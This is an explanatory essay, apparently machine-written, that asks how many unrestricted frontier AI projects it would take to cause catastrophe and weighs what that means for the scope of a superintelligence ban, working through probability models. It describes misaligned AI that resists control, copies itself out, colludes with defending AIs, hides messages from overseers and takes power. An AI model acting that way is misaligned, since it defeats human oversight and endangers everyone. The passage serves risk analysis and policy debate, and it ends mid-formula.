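# How many unrestricted frontier AI projects it would take to cause catastrophe, and what that means for the scope of a ban

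## What the question asks

Several AI companies say they want to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some researchers and politicians want governments to ban it. But any ban may miss a company outside the law's reach, a country that refuses to sign, or a hidden laboratory. How much these gaps matter depends on how many projects without enforced limits it would take to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, a single gap can make the ban fail. If it takes several, or if the rest of the world could stop or contain one, governments could leave some actors unrestricted and still remove most of the danger.

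In this dispute, "catastrophe" means either permanent loss of human control over AI or deaths on a global scale. One can happen without the other. For example, a pandemic that terrorists engineered with an AI system's help could kill people on a global scale while humans kept control of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think humanity would probably survive disasters caused by people misusing AI as a tool. They treat AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity as the greater and less reversible danger.

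### Where the dispute comes from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *Time* that this was far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown. Later that year hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

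The strictest answer is that one project would be enough. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, give this answer in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and the current understanding of AI. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. Scher and colleagues at MIRI then drafted a treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like.

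The argument reached legislators and company heads in 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a call for a slowdown. On 23 September, American lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The same day, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

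Amodei wants the industry to slow down but not stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI took a similar position on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue both for continuing to build smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Greg Casar, one of the bill's sponsors in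 Congress, was not satisfied with Amodei's position. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his reply that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

### What a frontier project needs

A frontier project has enough computing power and skill to train AI systems at least as capable as the best that now exist. Training means running huge quantities of data through specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and train it further. Frontier training takes thousands of chips and so much electricity that Scher and colleagues list power consumption among the clues that could lead inspectors to a hidden site. It also takes good algorithms, which are the methods for turning data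 into capability, and people who can improve them. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to contribute to such research.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand would cost a little over $300 million, not including buildings and power lines. Such costs keep most of the world out of frontier training, which is why many proposals for a ban start with the chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that chips are a practical target because large numbers of them are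 hard to hide and easy to count, and because their supply chain is concentrated.

Copying a trained model is much easier than repeating its training, because a thief needs only the file of weights that a developer may have spent months and hundreds of millions of dollars producing.

### Four kinds of unrestricted project

An unrestricted project is a frontier AI project under no enforced limit. Four kinds of project fit this definition, and a government would have to deal with each differently.

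The most familiar kind of project is a company that continues to develop AI legally. Barnett and Scher call a world in which governments let private firms develop AI with minimal intervention "Light-Touch". They consider it extremely unsafe, partly because the firms race one another. A national law can end this kind of project inside one country. This may be harder if the firm works through foreign subsidiaries, a question Barnett and Scher leave open.

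Treaty members would have to persuade or force a non-party state, a country that has not joined the agreement, to comply. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that no country would refuse if its leaders understood the threat, since nobody wants to die. They still plan for a leader who does not understand it, and would accept military action by the treaty's members as a last resort. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that an actor who does not believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever others do, and would not want a general slowdown even if everyone else accepted one. A new government may also pull its country out of the treaty, and if the treaty has let members keep their chips, that country will already have the hardware.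 Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own draft, which lets existing chips keep running under supervision.

A covert project is hidden inside a country that has signed the ban. The other parties must find it before they can act, and each will suspect the others of hiding one. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that governments might build them once they understood what superintelligence would mean for their power. Much of their draft treaty therefore deals with locating chips, monitoring their use and interviewing researchers.

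Finally, a group may start from a model that someone else trained, using either stolen weights or weights the developer published (an open-weight model). The group counts as a frontier project if it can train the model further and reach or pass the frontier, but not if it only runs the model on a few chips. Barnett and Scher expect that companies will develop advanced systems before they can secure the weights against foreign states, and that adversaries will steal them. They add that spreading a model that does little harm itself can still be dangerous if the model helps with AI research, because more actors can then work at the frontier. A ban on large training runs does nothing about copies already in circulation. If a model is dangerous merely to run, as Scher and colleagues observe, governments would also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive supervision.

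The kinds overlap in practice. For example, a state outside the treaty might steal weights from a company still working legally and continue training them in a secret facility.

### Three questions in one

"How many would it take?" combines three questions: how many unrestricted projects will reach a dangerous level, how likely each of those is to end in catastrophe, and whether everyone else can stop or contain a project that is going wrong. Two people can therefore both answer "one" for different reasons. One may think that any project that reaches superintelligence will almost certainly lose control of it. The other may think a careful builder has quite good odds of keeping control, but see no way to rescue the world if a builder fails.

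How many projects reach a dangerous level depends on where that level lies, and Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would reach it. The number also depends on time, since a restriction that leaves one dangerous project this year may leave several after five years. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to match today's best models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer a trailing project would then need to reach superintelligence.

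Published estimates are of limited help in judging the chance that a single project ends in catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Both figures cover all AI developers together, so neither can be read as the risk from one project. The risk may also differ between projects. In Carlsmith's invented example of a race between two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Amodei argues that the risk is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see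 inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think such differences in care hardly matter with present methods.

Stopping a project is a different task from containing the system it produces. Before a dangerous system exists, other states can cut off the project's chips, impose sanctions, sabotage the work or bomb the building. Once it exists, they may face software that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. Barnett and Scher list how to shut down such a system as an unsolved research problem, and suggest computer worms as a possible analogy. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always keep up. They give biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheap and protection is infeasible, and warn that attackers may have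 better tools for a while even where defenders eventually win.

A gap in a ban leads to catastrophe only if some unrestricted project reaches the dangerous level, that project goes wrong, and the other projects fail to stop it. A defender of partial restrictions can therefore dispute any of these steps. The defender of a near-total ban has to argue for all three, but doesn't have to show that any of them is certain, since Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent chance of extinction as unacceptable.

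### The scope of a ban

"Ban" can mean very different measures, which vary in whom they bind, where they apply, which activities they cover, above what threshold, and for how long. A ban may bind companies but exempt a government's own laboratories, or it may apply in only one country. Barnett and Scher want a global halt, but they think a domestic one might come first and allow time for negotiation, provided the country that stops has a large enough lead.

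A ban could cover the long initial training run, the later refinement of the model, its use, or research into better algorithms. Campaigners disagree about which of these to forbid. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* argues for prohibiting superintelligence itself. It opposes a ban on data centres in the United States alone, which it regards as damaging to the country.

The threshold sets how large or how capable a system must be before the rule applies. Inspectors can check a limit in FLOP, but as algorithms improve, developers get more capability out of the same number of operations, so an unchanged limit allows stronger models each year. Proposed durations range from months to decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that states could sustain a halt for several decades, because many actors might build dangerous AI, political leadership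 changes, and it is difficult to check what researchers do with algorithms.

A near-total ban is meant to leave no unrestricted project anywhere capable of reaching the dangerous level. A partial restriction knowingly leaves out some actors, places, activities or levels of capability. The same measure can be near-total on one dimension and partial on another. For example, the American bill of September 2026 would permanently forbid any person or organisation to develop, deploy, own or finance superintelligence, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). That is about as complete as a ban can be on persons, activities and duration, but it covers only one country, although the bill instructs the government to seek international agreements.

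The bill's second, weaker measure would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is working (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's falls below that limit, so it would remain legal in the United States during the pause. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit the same run everywhere, because its limit is ten times lower.

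## Is one project enough? The arguments from principle

Aaron Scher of MIRI argued in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that a treaty must cover the whole Earth because superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten everyone. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no experiment can test this claim, and people on both sides reason from what such a system could do and what obstacles it would face.

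### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Yudkowsky and Soares take a whole book to make their case, but the part that concerns the number of projects comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Present methods do not let developers control what an AI system wants.
2. A superintelligence that wanted the wrong things would act in ways that kill everyone.
3. Nobody could stop it.
4. Therefore everyone dies whoever builds it, and one builder is enough.

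Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it reliably acts to bring it about. Developers cannot write wants into a model directly, so they reward behaviour they like during training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system can learn to behave well without acquiring the aims its developers intended. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of their book in the American magazine The Argument, finds this plausible for today's products. OpenAI keeps adjusting how much ChatGPT flatters its users, and Elon Musk cannot be sure that the next answer from Grok, his company's model, will match his politics. But the same models answer "what's 2+2?" correctly every time, so training does make some behaviour reliable. The reviewer was unsure, both before and after reading the book, whether developers could set a superintelligence's aims as reliably.

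Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the task is impossible. But developers may get only one attempt, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They can correct a weak system that misbehaves, but not one that has already taken control.

A superintelligence could kill everyone without hating them. It might use the oxygen in the atmosphere for some industrial purpose, or run machinery that gives off too much heat for people to survive. It might also kill humans to stop them from building a competing AI.

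To support the claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares point to chess, where programs easily beat the best human players, and compare the contest to a modern military fighting an army from the 1800s. In their book's fictional scenario, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but later causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to the AI for cures. They argue that a much cleverer opponent would find some method that no human had thought of, though they do not predict this particular attack. MIRI's definition of superintelligence, in *The Problem*, covers economic, scientific and military capacities as well as mental tasks. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that such a system would probably give whoever had it a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

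The claim that one project is enough depends on the premise that nobody could stop the system it builds. Suppose every superintelligence turned against humanity, but armies, engineers or other AI systems could reliably shut one down. A single project would then cause an emergency, perhaps a very destructive one, but the world would survive. If nobody could shut one down, the first project to build one would be fatal, however many others existed.

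If the premise about control is right, it would not matter who built the system, because a careful democracy could control it no better than a reckless dictator. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might accept a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone for a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power. But they think those odds are wrong, because nobody is close to being able to harness a superintelligence for any benefit.

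"One" here means one project that succeeds. The reviewer in The Argument agrees that a general superintelligence with its own goals would kill everyone, but doubts that anyone will build one, and expects systems that are superhuman only in some respects. The reviewer also points out that the book hardly defends its premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals. If developers could build one that only answered questions honestly, a project might succeed without producing anything that acts against people. A gap in a ban would still be unsafe, because companies want AI that acts independently, as an employee does, and are spending billions of dollars to get it.

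*The IABIED statement is not literally true* (the acronym stands for the book's title) disputes the premise about control. It describes how methods close to present ones might work. Developers give their models tasks lasting months, catch them when they go wrong, and retrain them. Several copies of a model examine each action from different angles and stop any that breaks the rules. A reader replied that the book's title does not exclude every such possibility. The reader compared it to saying that more than a billion people would die if a nuclear power launched most of its missiles, where it would be pedantic to object that the missiles could all be fired into the ocean. This is a fair defence of the title as a prediction, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) likewise presents loss of control as the default outcome. But if some builders could succeed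 by taking enough care, it again matters who they are and how many others are trying.

### One destroyer or many contributors

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asked more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) whether some technology might, by default, destroy the civilisation that invents it. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. His hypothesis is that the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world had far stronger policing or global government than it has now. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it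 is false.

Black balls differ in how many people it takes to do the damage. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. One bomber could not devastate civilisation, but hundreds could if each destroyed a city. In another example, a team of five semi-skilled people works for a year. One such team is enough if it produces a germ that kills billions after a single release, whereas one small nuclear bomb would leave most cities standing. Bostrom calls a technology Type-1 when it enables so many people to cause mass destruction that some of them almost certainly will.

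Bostrom also imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. Here no single driver or factory does noticeable harm, and nobody wants the result, but everyone gains a little by carrying on. He calls this pattern Type-2b. If an action would destroy civilisation once half the world's population took it, he suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income could tempt that many people to take it.

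The right scope for a ban depends on the pattern. If one release of a germ could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable if "even a single state" failed to control what its citizens do, so a near-total ban fits. With emissions, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and he thinks it tolerable if a few escape punishment, so a restriction with some gaps could be enough.

Bostrom also explains why reducing the number of dangerous people achieves little unless the number falls to zero. Nobody knows in advance how much harm each attacker could do. His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population. Reaching it would take about 1,200 attackers if each killed a million people, 120 if each killed ten million, 12 if each killed a hundred million, and two if each killed a billion. If these possibilities are about equally likely, halving the number of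 attackers prevents devastation only if the full number would have been enough to cause it and half would not. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, halving the number moves it by 0.3, and the range from 1,200 attackers down to one spans about 3, so the risk falls by about a tenth. Bostrom's own estimate of the reduction is 5 or 10 per cent.

There are far fewer frontier AI projects than potential bombers, which makes a ban more promising. Bostrom thinks that as long as a dangerous technology still requires special equipment or expertise, screening the people with access can substantially reduce the risk and buy time for other measures. But AI projects pose an added difficulty because, unlike bombers, their builders could cause a catastrophe without wanting to destroy anything.

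Bostrom describes two ways people could destroy civilisation without wanting to. They may misjudge a technology. Scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. People may also understand the danger but proceed because they fear a rival. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks its leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, to avoid the risk of a Nazi monopoly. Both could happen in a race to superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single project that built superintelligence out of ordinary ambition would do as much damage as Bostrom's germ.

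A single project can also make many other actors dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that widespread AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. If one unrestricted project published the weights of a model with these skills, the result could be something like Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, even if the project never lost control of its own AI.

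The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than before with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warns that policies designed around extreme, unlikely cases tend to be bad. Bostrom's general remedy lends that warning some support. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device that films them constantly, which he calculates would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He admits that such surveillance could entrench a tyranny. A ban on frontier AI need not go that far while projects require thousands of chips, since inspectors can watch data centres instead of people. It would have to become more intrusive if projects came to need less equipment.

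### Could the world contain a rogue system?

Critics of the book focus on the premise that nobody could stop a superintelligence. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with its builders', would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. This complaint has some merit, because if a superintelligence is by definition better than humanity at everything, including war, unaided humans would lose. But it does not follow from the definition that anyone can build such a system, or that humans would have to face it without help.

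#### Defence by other AI systems

Amodei's hope that good AI systems will protect people from bad ones depends on whether the good ones can keep up. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the underlying idea the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that if some AI systems reliably serve people, they can copy whatever strategy works for a rogue system, so the result depends on which side has more resources. A single rogue project facing several larger, well-behaved ones would probably lose.

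Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another part of their online supplement, that AIs clever enough to matter would probably collude. They compare the arrangement to a few children supposedly governing a city of sociopaths. The children can set the factions against one another and pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can take the chest. Today's models can already communicate in ways that people do not notice. The reviewer in The Argument mentions one AI that conveyed its favourite animal to another through what looked like an ordinary sequence of numbers.

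The comparison with sociopaths assumes that the defending systems also have the wrong goals. That follows if no developer can control an AI's goals, in which case every additional AI is another potential threat. But if most developers succeed and one fails, it is unclear why the systems that serve people would cooperate with the one that doesn't.

Defence could fail even without collusion. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when many AI agents resemble one another, a single unusual input can make them all go wrong at once. The people overseeing them may then be reassured because every agent agrees with great confidence. The warning concerns AI agents checking one another's work, which is very different from fighting a superintelligence, but a defence that relies on several AI systems is much weaker if they share a flaw.

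A ban that stops all the law-abiding projects but misses a covert one may also leave no AI of comparable strength to defend against the covert project's system. A partial restriction that let trustworthy projects continue could preserve some defenders, but it would also leave more projects that might lose control of their systems. People would also have to let the defending systems act faster than humans can supervise, which means giving up some of the control they were trying to protect.

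#### Attack and defence

People could also prepare ordinary defences before anyone builds the dangerous system. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks, so that the protection arrives first. This works only if protection is possible, and he suspects that no technology can fully protect cities against nuclear weapons. Many strategists credit the relative stability of the later Cold War to deterrence by submarines, which could survive a first strike and retaliate. Threats of retaliation have less effect on a government that believes its AI project is safe, and it is unclear how they would affect a rogue AI.

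Defence may also come too late. Bostrom describes a laboratory publishing a result that a blogger then turns into instructions for mass killing, which leaves the authorities hours or days to respond. In the book's story of the virus, people do not know that an attack has begun. Defenders have one advantage with software, because they can use the same AI as an attacker to find and repair weaknesses in their own programs first, but they cannot repair weaknesses in human bodies as quickly.

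Defenders have to guard against every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. This is a strong reason to doubt that good defences in most areas would be enough. But a successful attack would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. A rogue system that broke into a bank would still need to take many more steps to kill billions of people or take permanent control, and each step would give people another chance to notice and respond.

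#### Factories, money and allies

A rogue AI would begin as software on someone else's computers. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs no smarter than humans could overcome this handicap, because they could quickly rival humanity in numbers and resources. He asks us to imagine a huge and rapidly growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them even though they have no bodies here, and should worry about a large population of AIs for the same reason.

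It might not be hard for such AIs to obtain money and allies. AI agents already run social media accounts and vending machines, and according to the reviewer in The Argument, some have organised events or persuaded people to give them a lot of money. They are not good at these things yet. The reviewer also doubts that people would follow a careful plan for confining a superintelligence, because they already readily run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it.

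In Karnofsky's argument, a project's size matters because copies of a model need chips to run on. A covert project with ten thousand chips could run only a small fraction as many AIs as the rest of the world could. Its human-level systems would have to steal computing power or win people over before they could threaten everyone. A superintelligence might need far fewer copies, because it could find better plans and invent better technology. A lack of factories and money is therefore a greater obstacle for a small project's human-level systems than for the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

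#### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. New methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into useful products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because a system must prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusts it with major decisions. On this view, a rogue AI would have little power to abuse, and society would have time to adapt. They would rather help society withstand and recover from failures than try to keep AI in a few hands, which they think would be hard to enforce and would probably make the world more fragile.

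In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to overcome such caution. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that slow adoption limits only the power that people choose to give an AI. A system able to break into computers and deceive people could take power without anyone's approval. The two views differ mainly on whether intelligence alone would bring that kind of power, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

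How suddenly AI improves also matters. If dangerous abilities appear gradually, weaker systems will probably fail in visible ways first, and governments can respond. The reviewer in The Argument thinks the weakest part of the book's case is the possibility that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

### Catastrophe without a culprit

Stopping the most dangerous project would do little good if the harm came from many projects and their customers together. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his scenario, competing firms sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make faster and more profitable decisions, and the others fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they can supply everything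 they need without human workers. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and courts find no harm to act on because goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving human interests, society depends on them too much to shut them down. Production then gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch retells the story with different details, such as software replacing engineers before managers, or banks automating instead of dropping out of the system. The ending stays the same, because competition rewards whoever automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company or AI system would likewise not be enough, and he thinks it might even be harder than changing the conditions under which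 they all compete. In one version, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries then have to follow or fall behind. A small gap in regulation can widen this way even if it does little harm at first.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions that now serve people reasonably well might stop doing so. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of its output goes to labour. Businesses therefore need people as customers and workers, and governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, businesses and governments would have much less reason to look after people. States that live on oil revenue are a partial example, since they depend less on their citizens' taxes and can give less weight to their wishes.

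Attempts to repair one institution could weaken another. For example, a government might tax AI companies and share the money among people who had lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot meet their basic needs. Either outcome could happen without any AI seizing power, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

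Critch's companies use up the air their shareholders breathe because their software learned whatever aims had produced good business results, and nobody can tell exactly what those aims are. One objection is that a company whose AI truly served its shareholders would not do this. Kulveit and colleagues do not need to assume that the AI's aims differ from the owners'. Owners might all dislike where the economy was heading and still automate, because anyone who held back alone would lose out. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They describe how it could happen but do not estimate its probability, and no past economy has run without human labour. Governments might also agree on limits once the damage became obvious.

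*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A restriction on the whole industry could interrupt that progress, but finding and closing one covert project would not.

In these scenarios, "many" refers mainly to the businesses, governments and individuals that use AI. A single legal company could train the model they all use, so the number of frontier projects might be as low as one. A covert project would contribute very little, because it could not sell its model openly. The danger resembles Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, and a ban could work despite a few violators as long as others did not follow them. But the ban would need to cover more than frontier training, since businesses can replace workers with existing models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling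 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the remedy outside AI development, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people can still meet their needs.

### What would have to be true

One project is enough if it can produce a system that causes a catastrophe before anyone can stop it. This could happen because the system is far more capable than all its opponents, because the AI systems meant to defend people join it or share a flaw, or because it uses a weapon that no one can defend against. A catastrophe also requires that the project's builders either lose control of the system or intend the harm.

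The threshold is several only if the world can contain some rogue systems but not an unlimited number. For example, defenders might have enough computing power to defeat one small project but not three large ones at once. Or each project might do serious but limited damage, like the bombers who each destroy one city. The exact number would depend on the size of the projects, since one project with half the world's chips could be more dangerous than ten small ones.

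It would take many projects to cause catastrophe if no system ever gains enough of an advantage to take over, and the catastrophe instead comes from competition that leads most businesses and governments to replace people with AI. This also requires that each decision to replace people does little harm by itself, and that the competitors can't agree on a limit.

The number of unrestricted projects needed to cause a catastrophe can also change. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, smaller disruptions may gradually weaken society until a single critical event causes a catastrophe. A country that had already handed its banks, power stations and army to AI would be easier for a rogue system to take over. Widespread adoption could therefore reduce the number needed from several to one.

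## How risk grows with the number of projects

Every additional unrestricted project is another chance for things to go wrong, and what a ban achieves depends on how those chances combine.

### Independent projects

Let p be the chance that one unrestricted project causes a catastrophe within a fixed period, such as ten years. It combines the chances that the project reaches a dangerous level of capability, goes wrong and defeats containment. Let n be the number of such projects. Suppose for now that they are equally risky and independent, meaning that what happens in one does not change the odds in another.

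Each project then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the period without a catastrophe. The world gets through only if every project does, and the chance of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk per project | Ten projects | Five projects | One project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 22.6% | 5% |
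| 10% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 50% |

If each of ten projects carries a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, a partial ban reduces the total risk almost in proportion to the number of projects it closes, because two projects would rarely both cause one. Closing five roughly halves the risk, and closing nine removes about nine-tenths of it. A government that cannot close the last project still has good reason to close the others.

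If each of ten projects has an independent 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, closing five lowers the total risk only from 99.9 to 96.9 per cent. Closing nine still leaves a 50 per cent risk, so closing the last project lowers it by about as much as closing the first nine. A ban therefore has to cover nearly every project to reduce the risk much.

The same arithmetic affects how builders see their own responsibility. Adding a project to n existing ones raises the total risk by p(1 − p)^n. If each project has a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the tenth adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen even without him. If nine others were already building at that risk, he would be almost right that his own project made no difference, but each of the nine could say the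 same. At 1 per cent each, the excuse is much weaker, because the tenth project adds nearly as much risk as the first.

"How many would it take?" could also mean how many projects would make a catastrophe more likely than not. The answer is 69 if each project carries a 1 per cent risk, 14 at 5 per cent, and 7 at 10 per cent. At 50 per cent, one project gives even odds. People who disagree about the number of projects may therefore be disagreeing about the risk each project carries.

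The risk also grows over time. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a catastrophe if it has not yet done so. Running it for ten months is as risky as running ten such projects for one month, and over five years the risk reaches 45 per cent. A ban that leaves one project running may therefore only postpone the danger, unless people use the time to make the project safer or find a way to stop it.

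The calculations so far assume that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the world could contain one rogue system but not two. A single remaining project would then be tolerable, and partial bans would work better than the table suggests. If each project has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of two or more failures is about 0.43 per cent for ten projects and 0.10 per cent for five, so halving the number of projects removes more than three-quarters of the risk. If each project has a 50 per cent chance of failure, however, the chance of two or more failures is still 81 per cent with five projects.

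### A shared cause

Frontier projects are so similar that it isn't safe to assume they would fail independently. Scher and colleagues attribute much of the danger to deep learning, the method used to build today's frontier models. If deep learning reliably gives powerful systems the wrong goals, every project that uses it has the same flaw. How often real systems fail together has to be estimated from incident records, but a simple model shows why it matters.

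Suppose there is a chance q that a shared flaw makes every project fail. Otherwise, each fails independently with chance p. The total risk is:

q + (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

If the chance of a catastrophic flaw shared by all projects (q) is 30 per cent, and each project's chance of an independent failure (p) is 5 per cent, ten projects carry a total risk of about 58 per cent. The shared flaw contributes 30 percentage points. In the other 70 per cent of cases, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one project fails independently, which adds 28 points. A single project still carries a risk of about 33.5 per cent, so closing nine of the ten projects removes less risk (about 25 points) than closing the last one (about 33.5 points).

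In the extreme case, the projects all succeed or all fail together. The risk is then q whether there is one project or a hundred, and only closing every project reduces it. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably turn out well, but sees a 30 per cent chance of a fatal shared flaw, could therefore favour a near-total ban for the same reason as Yudkowsky and Soares, who think such a flaw is almost certain.

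A shared cause also makes a world with many projects safer than it would be if their risks were independent. Ten independent projects that each carried a 33.5 per cent risk would have a 98 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 58 per cent in the example. So if projects tend to fail together, adding or closing some of them changes the total risk less.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, which examines how developers could show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, give a rule for combining two risks that does not assume independence:

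P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

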